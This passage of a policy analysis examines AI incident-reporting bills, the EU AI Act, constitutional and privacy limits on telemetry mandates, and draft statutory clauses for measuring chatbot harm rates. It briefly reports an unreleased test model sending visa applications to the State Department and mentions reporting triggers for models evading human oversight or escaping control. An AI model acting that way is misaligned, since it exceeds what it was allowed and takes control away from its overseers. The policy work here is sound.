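The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan U.S. House bill. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and would require every developer above it to report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Developers would have to report within 72 hours of learning enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident occurred.

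Its definition of an incident is broader than California's, because loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights would count even if nobody was hurt. The penalty is also heavier, at up to $1 million per violation per day, so a report filed 30 days late could cost $30 million. The daily maximum is about 36 times the one for automated-vehicle crash reports.

Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need an annual outside audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation and give it access to their records and systems. The verifier would report to the government at least every six months. It could ask for usage logs if it needed them to judge how well a company monitors risk, but its job would be to assess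 catastrophic risk, so it would have little reason to ask about self-harm.

The bill requires an incident report to contain only three things: the date, why the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. The Under Secretary could add others by regulation, possibly including exposure, such as the number of conversations. Incident reports would still be a poor source for the denominator of an industry-wide incident rate, because only companies with incidents would file. If one developer had four incidents in 100 million conversations and two others had none in 300 million between them, the rate calculated from the reports would be 0.04 per million, four times the true industry rate of 0.01.

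The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would be broader. The Commerce Department would decide which developers it covers. Those developers would have seven days to report if they knew or reasonably believed, for example, that a model had tried to evade human oversight or had shown a dangerous new ability to help with cyberattacks or weapons. They would also have to report near misses that only luck had prevented from becoming serious.

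Commerce could subpoena records to check compliance, which the FRONTIER Act's reporting section does not allow, and could impose penalties of up to $2 million a day. In return, the government generally could not use the reports to regulate or penalise the company that filed them. That should encourage companies to report candidly, but an agency that spotted a pattern in the reports might have to find the same facts elsewhere before acting against the company.

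Neither bill has advanced far. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to two House committees on 23 July 2026. The incident-reporting bill went to committee in June, according to LegiScan's *US HB9477* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Bills not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) argues that a federal standard is possible but that differing state laws will persist.

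### What a federal law would do to the state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for incident reporting, outside auditing, and transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. The bill bars states from enforcing such obligations as well as from adopting them, which would weaken a state's argument that a law already in force imposes nothing new.

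An earlier draft would have limited the ban to three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's section on state laws has no end date.

SB 243 would probably remain in force under the federal bill, which lets states regulate companies that only deploy AI and protects state laws on harm to minors, including content that promotes self-harm. A future state law about adults would be less secure. If a state required OpenAI to report every conversation in which its self-harm safeguards failed, OpenAI could argue that Congress had blocked the requirement. The bill's description of incident reporting includes a "material failure of a safety mitigation" and does not expressly limit that phrase to catastrophic risk. OpenAI could make this argument even though the federal law would not collect the same information.

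Meanwhile, the Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without a new statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC has contested every such attempt since December 2025. Congress has a much stronger claim to override state law than a president or an agency acting alone.

### The laws compared

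| Law or bill | Who must report | What triggers a report | Must use be logged? | Must exposure be reported? | Who can demand more | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Providers | Serious incident, usually within 15 days | Yes, with logs kept for six months | No | National authorities | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk (in force) | Providers | Serious incident, without undue delay | No | No | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
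| SB 53 (in force) | Developers above 10^26 operations | Critical safety incident, within 15 days | No | No | No specific power | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers above 10^26 operations, in New York | Known or reasonably suspected incident, within 72 hours | No | No | State office, by making rules | $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 243 (first reports July 2027) | Companion-chatbot operators | Annual deadline | No, but operators must count referrals | No | No specific power | Private lawsuits |
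| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers above 10^26 operations | Reasonable belief, within 72 hours | No | No | Commerce, by making rules | $1 million per day |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Developers that Commerce designates | Knowledge or reasonable belief, within seven days | No | No | Commerce, by rule or subpoena | $2 million per day |

The EU's rules for high-risk systems come closest to providing the two figures needed for a harm rate, the number of harms and the amount of use. The provider must collect performance data, the logs should show at least some of the use, and an authority can demand to see them. But the authority would have to calculate the rate separately for each provider, using whatever measures that provider had chosen.

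The EU's Digital Services Act, which isn't specific to AI, already requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average number of monthly users in the EU every six months. An AI law could apply the same rule to chatbots, which would quickly provide a crude measure of exposure to use as the denominator when calculating incident rates.

### Do existing duties leave a trace when AI fails?

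Most of these laws are too new to have a track record. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) looked for signs that companies already do what such laws require. It started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. It kept those from 2020 to 2026 and removed scams, deliberate misuse, copyright disputes and other cases of limited relevance, which left 480.

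Software then searched each record for evidence of actions such as monitoring the system, reporting the incident or withdrawing the product. The researchers compared the results with nine provisions from the AI Act, the EU's data-protection law and NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk.

The study found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 describes for 77.1% of incidents. It found no sign of a report for 82.9% of incidents where Article 73 would call for one. Companies were better at reacting, since 57.5% of incidents led to some kind of recall, suspension or withdrawal, usually after outside pressure.

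These figures do not show that companies broke the law. The high-risk duties have not begun, and many of the incidents happened before the AI Act existed. News stories also rarely mention a company's internal monitoring or its confidential reports to a regulator. For the data-protection rules, there was too little evidence to classify 92.2% of the 219 relevant incidents.

The study found that companies' own monitoring caught only 24 of the 480 incidents. Of those, 21 (87.5%) showed full or partial compliance with the AI Act's monitoring duty, compared with about 24 (5.3%) of the incidents that outsiders found.

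Part of this gap comes from the method. Mumtaz and colleagues used how an incident came to light as one sign of monitoring, so an incident that a company caught itself was always likely to score well. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether monitoring improves compliance in other ways. The researchers also warn that companies with good monitoring may be better run in general, and that problems a company finds and fixes quietly may never reach the database.

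The finding that outsiders (journalists, users, researchers and courts) discovered 95% of incidents is more useful for judging the reporting laws, even if the true share is lower. Under a notice trigger, a developer's deadline may not start until an outsider reveals the failure. A duty to look for harm, as in Article 72, could make the deadline start sooner, but only if the company looks for the right kind of harm.

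### Does internal use count as deployment?

AI companies often use their most capable models themselves before selling them, for example to write code or run experiments. These models may have fewer safeguards and more access to company systems than the public versions. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines whether four sets of rules cover such use and finds gaps in all of them.

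The AI Act may cover models used only by their developer, depending on how one reads several provisions together. Its rules for AI systems apply when a company puts a system into service, which includes supplying it for the company's "own use". Its rules for general-purpose models refer only to placing a model on the market, which suggests that they would not cover a model used only by its developer. But the Act's introductory text says that a model counts as on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper argue that most internal models would meet this condition, since a company has to connect a model to tools before the model can do useful work.

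The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, and activity that takes place before release, so a company might argue that it is only doing research. Kwon and Casper think neither exemption should cover using a model to speed up the development of commercial products. Their reading is untested, but it seems the better one, because otherwise a company could describe almost any use by its engineers as research.

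California and New York define deployment as making a model available to a third party, then add separate duties for internal use. Large developers must send the state a confidential quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also review those risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines that word, so a company could run thousands of agents for months and still claim that its use was not yet extensive.

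The Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights from developers, but its ban on non-compliant deployment would apply only once a model leaves the developer's custody. The department also could not ask for a secret model without knowing that it existed.

The later FRONTIER Act deals with much of this. It defines deployment as release to a third party, but its incident reports, quarterly summaries and emergency orders would also cover internal use. It also drops the word "extensively". A developer that lost control of an unreleased model would have to report the loss of control within 72 hours.

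An unreleased model can affect people outside the company, as when one of Anthropic's test models sent visa applications to the State Department. SB 53 would probably not have required the developer to report the applications, because nobody died or was injured and there was no obvious risk of a catastrophe. Whether the FRONTIER Act would require a report would depend on whether the applications amounted to "loss of control", which the bill doesn't define.

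Internal use should be the easiest kind for a company to measure. The company trains and hosts the model and employs the people who use it, so it could log every task and calculate incidents per 1,000 tasks without asking customers for anything. Regulators have the most difficulty checking this kind of use, because outside users, journalists and researchers cannot see it. California and New York require only summaries, and neither law gives the state a way to compare a summary with the underlying logs.

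## Which constitutional, privacy and procedural limits would a telemetry mandate face?

A law requiring AI companies to send a regulator regular figures on use and harm would probably be challenged in court, since companies are already challenging narrower disclosure laws. The constitutional objections are weakest when the law requires only simple counts of what happens on a company's own service, and stronger when it requires opinions, other companies' data, or users' conversations. A federal agency acting without a new statute would also have to show that its existing powers allow it to require the data.

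### Can an agency read a logging duty into a reporting power?

Until 2024, federal courts generally had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a case about the cost of monitoring, and held that judges must find the best reading themselves. A fisheries law let the regulator require boats to carry observers, and the regulator decided that it could also make Atlantic herring boats pay for them, at up to $710 a day. The Court sent the case back without deciding who had to pay.

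The "major questions" cases make it harder still for an agency to claim a large new power. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to make a decision of vast economic and political significance.

If the FTC used its power to require special reports to order every chatbot company to install permanent logging, the companies would argue that a duty to report information doesn't include a duty to build a system to record it. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act and NHTSA's statute both treat reporting and record-keeping separately, so a judge could infer that Congress spells out a record-keeping duty when it wants one. A duty to redesign a product goes further than a duty to keep records. If the order covered services that hundreds of millions of people use, the companies could also invoke the major questions doctrine.

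The FTC could reply that any duty to report future data involves some measurement, since nobody can report next month's total without counting. The 1978 ruling that upheld the FTC's line-of-business reports supports this. Under *Loper Bright*, courts must also respect a decision that Congress has expressly left to an agency. These arguments would probably protect an order for simple counts. They are much weaker for an order to build software into every product, and even NHTSA treats such design standards as outside its crash-reporting order.

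### Demands for company records

The Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, gives companies only modest protection against demands for their records. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld an FTC demand that salt producers file special reports showing that they were obeying an earlier order. The Court held that an agency may require corporate records without first suspecting a violation, as long as the agency has authority to make the inquiry, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant.

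A duty to keep records is also fairly safe from legal challenge. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Court upheld rules that made banks keep copies of customers' transactions, because the government does not search anything when a bank keeps its own records.

Legal problems arise when officials can inspect the records whenever they like. Los Angeles required hotels to record details about their guests and show the records to any police officer on demand. A hotelier who refused could go to jail. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court did not question the duty to keep the records, but it struck down the inspection rule because hoteliers had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced punishment.

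An AI law that gave officials a permanent login to a developer's servers, with fines for blocking it, could fail for the same reason. Legislators can avoid this fairly easily by letting the company contest a demand before penalties begin. Agency subpoenas already work this way, because the agency has to ask a court to enforce them.

A very broad demand for data may violate the Fourth Amendment even if companies can seek review before complying. In 2018, New York City ordered home-rental platforms to hand over data on all their hosts every month, including names and addresses. Airbnb sued, and in January 2019 a federal judge blocked the law because it probably violated the Fourth Amendment, largely because it demanded so many records with so little tailoring. The city later settled and adopted a narrower version. Requiring AI developers to report a monthly total would be much easier to defend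 than requiring a monthly upload of every chatbot conversation, which would be more intrusive than New York's law because people tell chatbots far more than a rental listing reveals.

Users may have rights of their own in these records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required police to get a warrant for a week of phone-location data, even though the phone company held it. Conversations about illness or suicide seem at least as private as a person's movements, but the Court has not decided whether the same rule covers them.

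### When is a required report compelled speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, and courts also apply it to reports the government requires from companies. How strictly they apply it depends on what the report contains.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require the missing information because it was purely factual and uncontroversial, and the requirement was reasonably related to preventing deception. Most other commercial speech falls under intermediate scrutiny, a stricter test that requires the government to show that a law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. Laws that compel other kinds of speech usually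 face strict scrutiny, which few survive.

California technology laws have failed strict scrutiny twice. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, objected to a law that made social media companies report whether and how they defined hate speech, disinformation and similar categories. The court said the law made companies take positions on controversial subjects. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), it rejected a duty to report on how online products might harm children, even though the reports would have been confidential.

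Confidentiality alone therefore doesn't protect a reporting law in the Ninth Circuit. Other appeals courts have been less strict. The Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025) describes how the D.C. Circuit applied something close to its most lenient review when an investment firm had to report its holdings to a regulator.

*Stolfi* upheld an Oregon law that requires drug companies to report their costs, profits and reasons for large price rises. The court found that the law survived intermediate scrutiny because it required economic information about particular products, not political opinions. The opinion mentions device makers' adverse-event reports to FDA as an example of a common reporting duty. Two of the three judges thought requirements to report to government should face strict scrutiny only if they demand a political or ideological statement,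 but the Ninth Circuit left open whether *X Corp.* allows that approach.

The same court made a distinction more useful for AI on 9 November 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. California's SB 253 requires large companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations (Scope 1), from the energy they buy (Scope 2), and from suppliers, customers and others they don't control (Scope 3). According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the court found the Scope 1 and 2 requirements probably valid and the Scope 3 requirement probably unconstitutional. It also ruled against SB 261, a second law that would require companies to assess their financial risks from climate change.

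No court has applied these rulings to AI harm counts. By analogy, they suggest the following:

| What an AI law might require | Closest ruling | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Users, conversations and flagged conversations on the company's own service | SB 253, Scopes 1 and 2 | Intermediate scrutiny, likely valid |
| Estimates of harm in customers' products or downloaded copies of a model | SB 253, Scope 3 | Strict scrutiny, likely invalid |
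| Predictions of how a product may harm children or society | *NetChoice*; SB 261 | Strict scrutiny, likely invalid |
| The company's definition of disinformation or extremism | *X Corp.* | Strict scrutiny, likely invalid |

The Scope 3 ruling creates the most difficulty for AI monitoring, because a developer often has to rely on its customers for information about harm. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies would have had to collect Scope 3 data from others or estimate it from industry averages. The court thought neither method accurate enough to justify the burden. A law could reduce this risk by making each deployer report on its own service, so that no company has to report on another's users.

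Companies can also object to the wording of a form. If it asks how many "harmful replies" a chatbot gave, the company can object that it has to condemn its own product. In upholding Scopes 1 and 2, the court stressed that companies did not have to "attribute culpability". A count of conversations that meet a published technical definition is closer to what the court upheld. The regulator could then publish its own judgement about which products are dangerous, without making the companies endorse it.

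The state also needs evidence that its law will work. The court credited studies showing that mandatory Scope 1 and 2 reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%. It rejected California's separate argument about misleading advertising because, Morrison Foerster reports, the record did not support it. A law requiring companies to report harm rates would be safer if the legislature had evidence that such reporting leads companies to fix faults or helps people choose products.

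*Sanchez* is a preliminary ruling, and a further appeal is possible. The trial judge must also decide whether the Scope 3 requirement can be separated from the rest of SB 253. If it can't, the whole law could be struck down, including the parts the appeals court found acceptable.

### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, covering 12 topics such as its sources, its size and whether it includes personal information. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued in December 2025. In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues.

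Extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that the judge treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people decide which model to use. He applied intermediate scrutiny rather than the more lenient *Zauderer* test because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown that it was likely to win.

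xAI also argued that the law was too vague to follow. The judge thought "high-level summary" was probably clear enough because a detailed list of contents followed it. A duty to report "harms" per "conversation" with neither term defined would be easier to attack.

The case is now before the Ninth Circuit, where a July brief from the Knight Institute (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026) supported greater transparency. xAI may be able to use academic criticism of laws like AB 2013. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that the disclosures these laws require often fall short of the laws' stated goals. The trial judge left room for such evidence, noting that the litigation might show that the summaries have limited use.

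A rate of dangerous replies would probably help a parent choose a chatbot more than a description of its training data, so the judge's reasoning should favour publishing such rates. That reasoning gives less support to confidential reports, because consumers can't use them to compare products. To justify those reports, a state would have to rely on its interest in finding and fixing dangerous products. But confidentiality would weaken a company's claim that the state was taking its trade secrets.

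### Trade secrets

xAI's complaint called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The leading case on this objection is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) secret health and safety data to register its pesticides, and Congress later let the agency publish such data. The Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property, so the government may have to pay compensation if it reveals one.

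The result depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted each piece of data. Between 1972 and 1978, the statute barred EPA from publishing anything that a company had marked as a trade secret, so revealing data submitted in those years could amount to a taking. Data submitted after the 1978 amendments had no such protection, because Monsanto knew that EPA could publish it and chose to register its products anyway.

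A law requiring AI reports should therefore settle what the regulator may publish, and do so before the first company files. Even then, companies can sometimes challenge the law successfully. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit struck down a Massachusetts law that required cigarette makers to give the state their ingredient lists and allowed it to publish them.

Usage totals are less likely to qualify for trade secret protection than recipes are. A developer that advertises its number of weekly users would struggle to show that its number of monthly conversations is a valuable secret. It would have a better claim over how its safety classifiers work, since people could use that information to evade them, and over raw logs, which competitors could use to train their own models.

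A trade-secret exemption can keep a lot of information from the public without any lawsuit. The Ninth Circuit noted that companies had made 4,865 trade-secret claims in 1,112 reports under Oregon's drug-price law by May 2020. The industry's trade association put the total above 10,500 by December 2023. The state can override a claim in the public interest but had never done so. California's SB 53 also lets AI developers remove trade secrets from what they publish, which the Institute for Law & AI says can reduce exposure to takings claims.

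### Why changing a federal form takes months

The Paperwork Reduction Act requires a federal agency to get approval from the White House budget office before it asks ten or more people or companies identical questions or imposes identical record-keeping duties on them. A rule that covers a whole class of companies counts as reaching ten, even if fewer exist. The Act does not bind states or cover demands made in an investigation of a particular company, such as those the FTC made to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026.

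The FTC's 2025 chatbot orders went to seven companies, below the threshold of ten. If the agency sent a new set of identical questions to those seven and to Anthropic, Chai and Nomi within a year, it would need approval.

An agency normally publishes its plan and takes comments for 60 days, then sends it to the budget office and allows another 30 days for comments. Approval lasts at most three years. To renew approval for the crash-reporting order, NHTSA published its first notice on 4 March 2026 and its second on 26 May. The second comment period ended 113 days after the first notice, and the budget office still had to decide whether to renew approval. A chatbot company that updates its model every month would release three or four versions in those 113 days.

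An agency has to seek approval again if it significantly changes an approved form. If it asked for the number of users and then realised that it also needed the number of conversations, adding that question could take another four or five months.

If approval lapses, as NHTSA's apparently did in 2026, the agency can't penalise anyone for failing to answer, and a company can raise this defence at any stage of a case. Companies with good relations with the agency may keep reporting anyway. But a lapse of a few months could interrupt a series of harm rates, perhaps just when a new model comes out.

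Congress can lower this risk by writing the reporting duty into the statute. Several appeals courts have rejected the paperwork defence from people who failed to file tax returns, because Congress, not the tax agency, had created the duty to file. Congress could also exempt an AI reporting programme from the Act or set a faster timetable. The delay has some value, though, because it lets companies point out questions that make no sense for their product.

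### Privacy laws that protect users

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that carry or store people's communications from disclosing the contents without consent or a specific exception, and from volunteering customer records to the government. Officials usually need a warrant to obtain contents.

Congress wrote the Act with email and rented computing in mind, and it is unsettled how far the Act covers chatbots. A chat with a model may have no second person to receive the message. The Act also covers companies that store or process data for the public, but it may not protect the contents of that data if the company can use them for other purposes, such as training.

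A regulator's general reporting power might not override this law. Congress could write an exception for safety research, but a state could not. Requiring developers to report counts that don't identify any customer should raise few problems.

EU data-protection law requires an organisation to have a legal reason for handling personal data. The organisation must collect no more than it needs and delete the data when the purpose ends. An EU or member-state law that requires logging can supply the legal reason, but an American law can't by itself. Conversations about self-harm also reveal information about health, which gets extra protection. A global chatbot company might therefore have to follow different retention rules for its European users.

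In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's highest court struck down a 2006 EU directive that made telecoms companies keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for between six months and two years. It did so partly because the directive covered practically everyone, including people with no link to any crime. A duty to store every chatbot conversation would need a much stronger justification, because it would also cover what people said, which the directive did not. The logs that the AI Act requires are easier to defend because they record events in a limited set of high-risk systems.

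### What happened when a court made OpenAI keep its logs

Civil-liberties groups object that any logging duty creates an archive that governments, litigants and hackers will later want to use. A copyright case showed how readily litigants seek such records. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models. The newspaper and other publishers wanted evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their work, and they feared that OpenAI was deleting it.

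On 13 May 2025, the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. It now had to keep those from the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and from business customers who used its API without a zero-retention contract. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise.

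OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy promises to users and was far broader than the case required. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected its appeal in June. Aidan Hunt, one of the users who tried to join the case, argued that the order amounted to a nationwide surveillance programme. Wang refused to let him intervene and rejected the comparison, because the order only required a private company to keep data for a lawsuit.

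On 9 October 2025, Wang approved the parties' agreement to end the arrangement. OpenAI's general duty to keep newly deleted chats had ended on 26 September, about four and a half months after it began. But OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already saved and continue preserving data from certain accounts that the publishers had identified.

A second dispute was over how many conversations the publishers could read. They asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. After the publishers accepted, OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant chats, arguing that more than 99.99% had nothing to do with the case. On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. She declined to reconsider in December, and Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

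The judges relied on three safeguards. The sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI held, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited who could see the sample. A safety regulator could ask for a similar sample to check a classifier's error rates, and this case would help it argue that the demand was reasonable.

The case also supports the privacy objection. OpenAI had kept the deleted chats only because of the lawsuit, but a logging law would create a permanent supply of such material for anyone with a subpoena. Removing names and account numbers would not fully protect users, because people describe their jobs, families and illnesses in the chats themselves. Unless the law restricts other uses, logs kept to study self-harm could be used in a divorce case.

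### Can companies report totals instead of conversations?

A company can avoid handing over most of this material if it analyses the conversations itself and reports only the results. Anthropic published one such system, Clio, in December 2024. A language model first summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and the model writes a title and description for each group. Clio then drops groups with too few users or conversations, and a final automated check looks for any private information that remains. Human analysts see the groups but not the underlying conversations.

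In June 2025, Anthropic reported that it had used Clio to analyse about 4.5 million conversations with its Claude chatbot and had classed 2.9% of them as emotional in purpose, such as seeking advice, counselling or companionship. A regulator could use a figure like this as a denominator without reading anyone's messages. A running total of flagged conversations would be even simpler.

The minimum group size protects privacy by hiding rare events, so it can also hide the most serious harms, which are rare. Service A in the earlier example had 300 incidents in 10 billion conversations. If those incidents fell into ten groups of 30 and the system hid any group smaller than 100, the report would show none of them. Combining the groups would show the total again but hide how the incidents differed.

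Sampling has a similar weakness. A random sample of 20 million of those 10 billion conversations would contain 0.6 incidents on average and have a 55% chance of containing none. Sampling works much better for common events. If a classifier flagged 0.1% of conversations, the same sample would contain about 20,000 flags.

Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee instead of a cut-off. It adds random noise to each published figure so that one person's data can barely affect the result. If M is the method that produces the figures, and D and D′ are two sets of data that differ only in one person's records, then for every set of possible results S:

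P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

A smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 0.1, adding or removing one person can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. If each person can change a count by no more than one, the standard method adds noise that keeps the published count within about 30 of the true count 95% of the time. That is tolerable for service A's 300 incidents, provided each involved a different user. For service B, which had two deaths, the published count could easily be 25 or below zero. Repeated reports also weaken the guarantee, so 12 monthly reports at ε = 0.1 would give only the protection of ε = 1.2 over the year.

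A regulator could avoid this loss of accuracy in its own files by having the company send it exact counts in confidence. The regulator could then add noise or combine categories before publication, and the people who might act on the two deaths would still see the exact count.

Totals are also hard to check. Shen and colleagues point out that outsiders can't verify most disclosures about training data by studying the finished model alone, and that checks may have to be prompted by complaints from people who know the facts. Harm totals have the same problem, so an independent reviewer still has to check the classifier against a sample of the original conversations.

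Aggregate totals cannot show what happened to a particular person. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Their complaint relies on what the chatbot told him and how its replies changed over several months. A monthly report of totals would have counted him as one flagged user among many and would not have recorded his death, which happened outside the chat.

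Totals also cannot establish the cause of a death or injury. If flagged conversations rise after an update, the new model may be worse, or more people in distress may have started using it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to follow individual users and a comparison group. They can do this only if the company still has the conversations when someone requests them.

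## What would a statute have to say to secure usage-normalised harm data?

A statute meant to yield harm rates would have to make companies count use, look for harm, and keep enough evidence for someone else to check the results. Most reform proposals concentrate on reports of individual incidents. The clauses below, which nobody has introduced as a bill, sketch the missing requirements for chatbots in the United States.

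### What reformers have proposed

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), Gailmard, Spence and colleagues proposed an adverse-event reporting system for AI, modelled on those for medicines and aviation. The main developers would have to report certain severe events, and anyone else could report voluntarily. The list of events would start narrow because broad criteria tend to overwhelm agencies with trivial reports. Companies that reported promptly and openly could get protection from punitive enforcement, unless they had been wilfully negligent. The researchers call usage statistics essential for interpreting incidents but put them outside the paper's scope, so their system would give an agency better incident counts but not incident rates.

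*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, recommends a very similar reporting system. Gailmard, Spence and their co-author Daniel Ho also worked on that report, so it is weaker support for their proposal than an independent recommendation would be. The report goes further on exposure, suggesting that companies that host models could publish regular figures on downloads, queries or users. It also suggests exempting developers from some mandatory reporting if they test enough before release and publish a summary. That exemption would be a mistake in a law meant to produce harm rates, because tests before release can't show what happens in use.

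The Future Society's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* (2026) is about coordination between countries. The non-profit wants governments, international bodies and AI companies to detect and respond to incidents together, and it advocates common reporting frameworks and early-warning systems. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reports that The Future Society has also called for a US incident database.

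The Future Society's plan would serve a different purpose from a telemetry law, because early warnings need to arrive sooner than a quarterly harm rate. But the plan would depend on national laws for its data. Gomez and Machado conclude in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that international triggers can work only if it is clear who has which data at each stage of an incident.

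### The clauses and the failures behind them

| Clause | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Coverage by number of users, whatever the intended use | A companion app can stay outside FDA's control by making no medical claims |
| Standing orders to all covered companies, special orders to one | The FTC's chatbot orders were a single request to seven companies |
| Duty to look for harm | Ford learned of a fatal crash from an online forum |
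| Schedule of denominators | The FTC asked for medians, which don't give total use |
| Log retention with limits | Nomi had stopped recording its error rates, while a court made OpenAI keep far more than the case needed |
| Study power with short deadlines | By 2015, manufacturers had completed 8 of 392 section 522 studies |
| Design power for new releases | A vehicle standard doesn't reach cars already sold |
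| Duties on deployers | Developers often can't see how customers use their models |
| Confidentiality and publication rules | Drug companies made thousands of trade-secret claims in Oregon |
| Penalties | Failing to file an FTC special report costs less than $1,000 a day |
| Review date | Some new cars may keep the five-second recording minimum of 2006 until 2031 |

### Who would have to report

A coverage clause might read:

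> Anyone who offers the public a conversational AI service in the United States must tell the agency each January how many accounts used it in the previous year. If more than 500,000 did, the quarterly duties apply, regardless of the service's stated purpose or who developed the model.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend matching the threshold to the law's aim. They warn against relying only on training compute, which doesn't reflect how widely people use a model, or on general measures of company size, which could miss a small developer with an influential model. The number of users is a much better threshold for a law about exposure.

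Every provider would file the January count because companies shouldn't decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The California report cites a New York AI law that let companies make that decision, and few companies then acted on the law.

The statute would impose the quarterly duty as a standing order, so it wouldn't depend on an agency renewing it. The agency could also send a special order to a single company, including one below the threshold, for example if a small app attracted many complaints for its size.

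### Counting use and looking for harm

Two more clauses would supply the denominator and the numerator:

> Each quarter, a covered provider must report the total number of accounts that used its service and the total number of conversations they had, by age group and model version. The agency must define each unit at least 90 days before providers have to count it.

> Each quarter, a covered provider must search its conversations for any that match the agency's published definitions. People must check random samples of the conversations its tools flagged and of those the tools did not flag. The provider must report the results, including its tools' mistakes.

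A requirement to report matches to a published definition should be harder to challenge under the First Amendment. The agency could follow Gailmard and colleagues' advice and start with only two definitions, one for users who express suicidal intent and one for replies that encourage self-harm.

The duty to search for harm matters most, because a developer that has to report only what it notices controls both what it sees and what it passes on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) calls this problem "detection asymmetry". South Korea's guidance for financial companies deals with part of it by requiring a report as soon as there is a concern that an incident may occur, but a company that isn't looking for incidents may never become concerned.

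The agency would need different units for other products, such as tasks and hours for AI agents. Stein and colleagues also suggest collecting usage by industry and region, but note that these figures could reveal gaps in the market to competitors. The agency could wait until it had a specific use for these breakdowns before collecting them.

### Keeping evidence and ordering studies

A provider could keep every conversation from a random 1 in 1,000 accounts for a year, then delete them. Sampling accounts is better than sampling single conversations because it preserves whole histories, which researchers need if a chatbot's replies change over months. It is also more intrusive, so the statute should limit the samples to safety research and bar their use in unrelated lawsuits.

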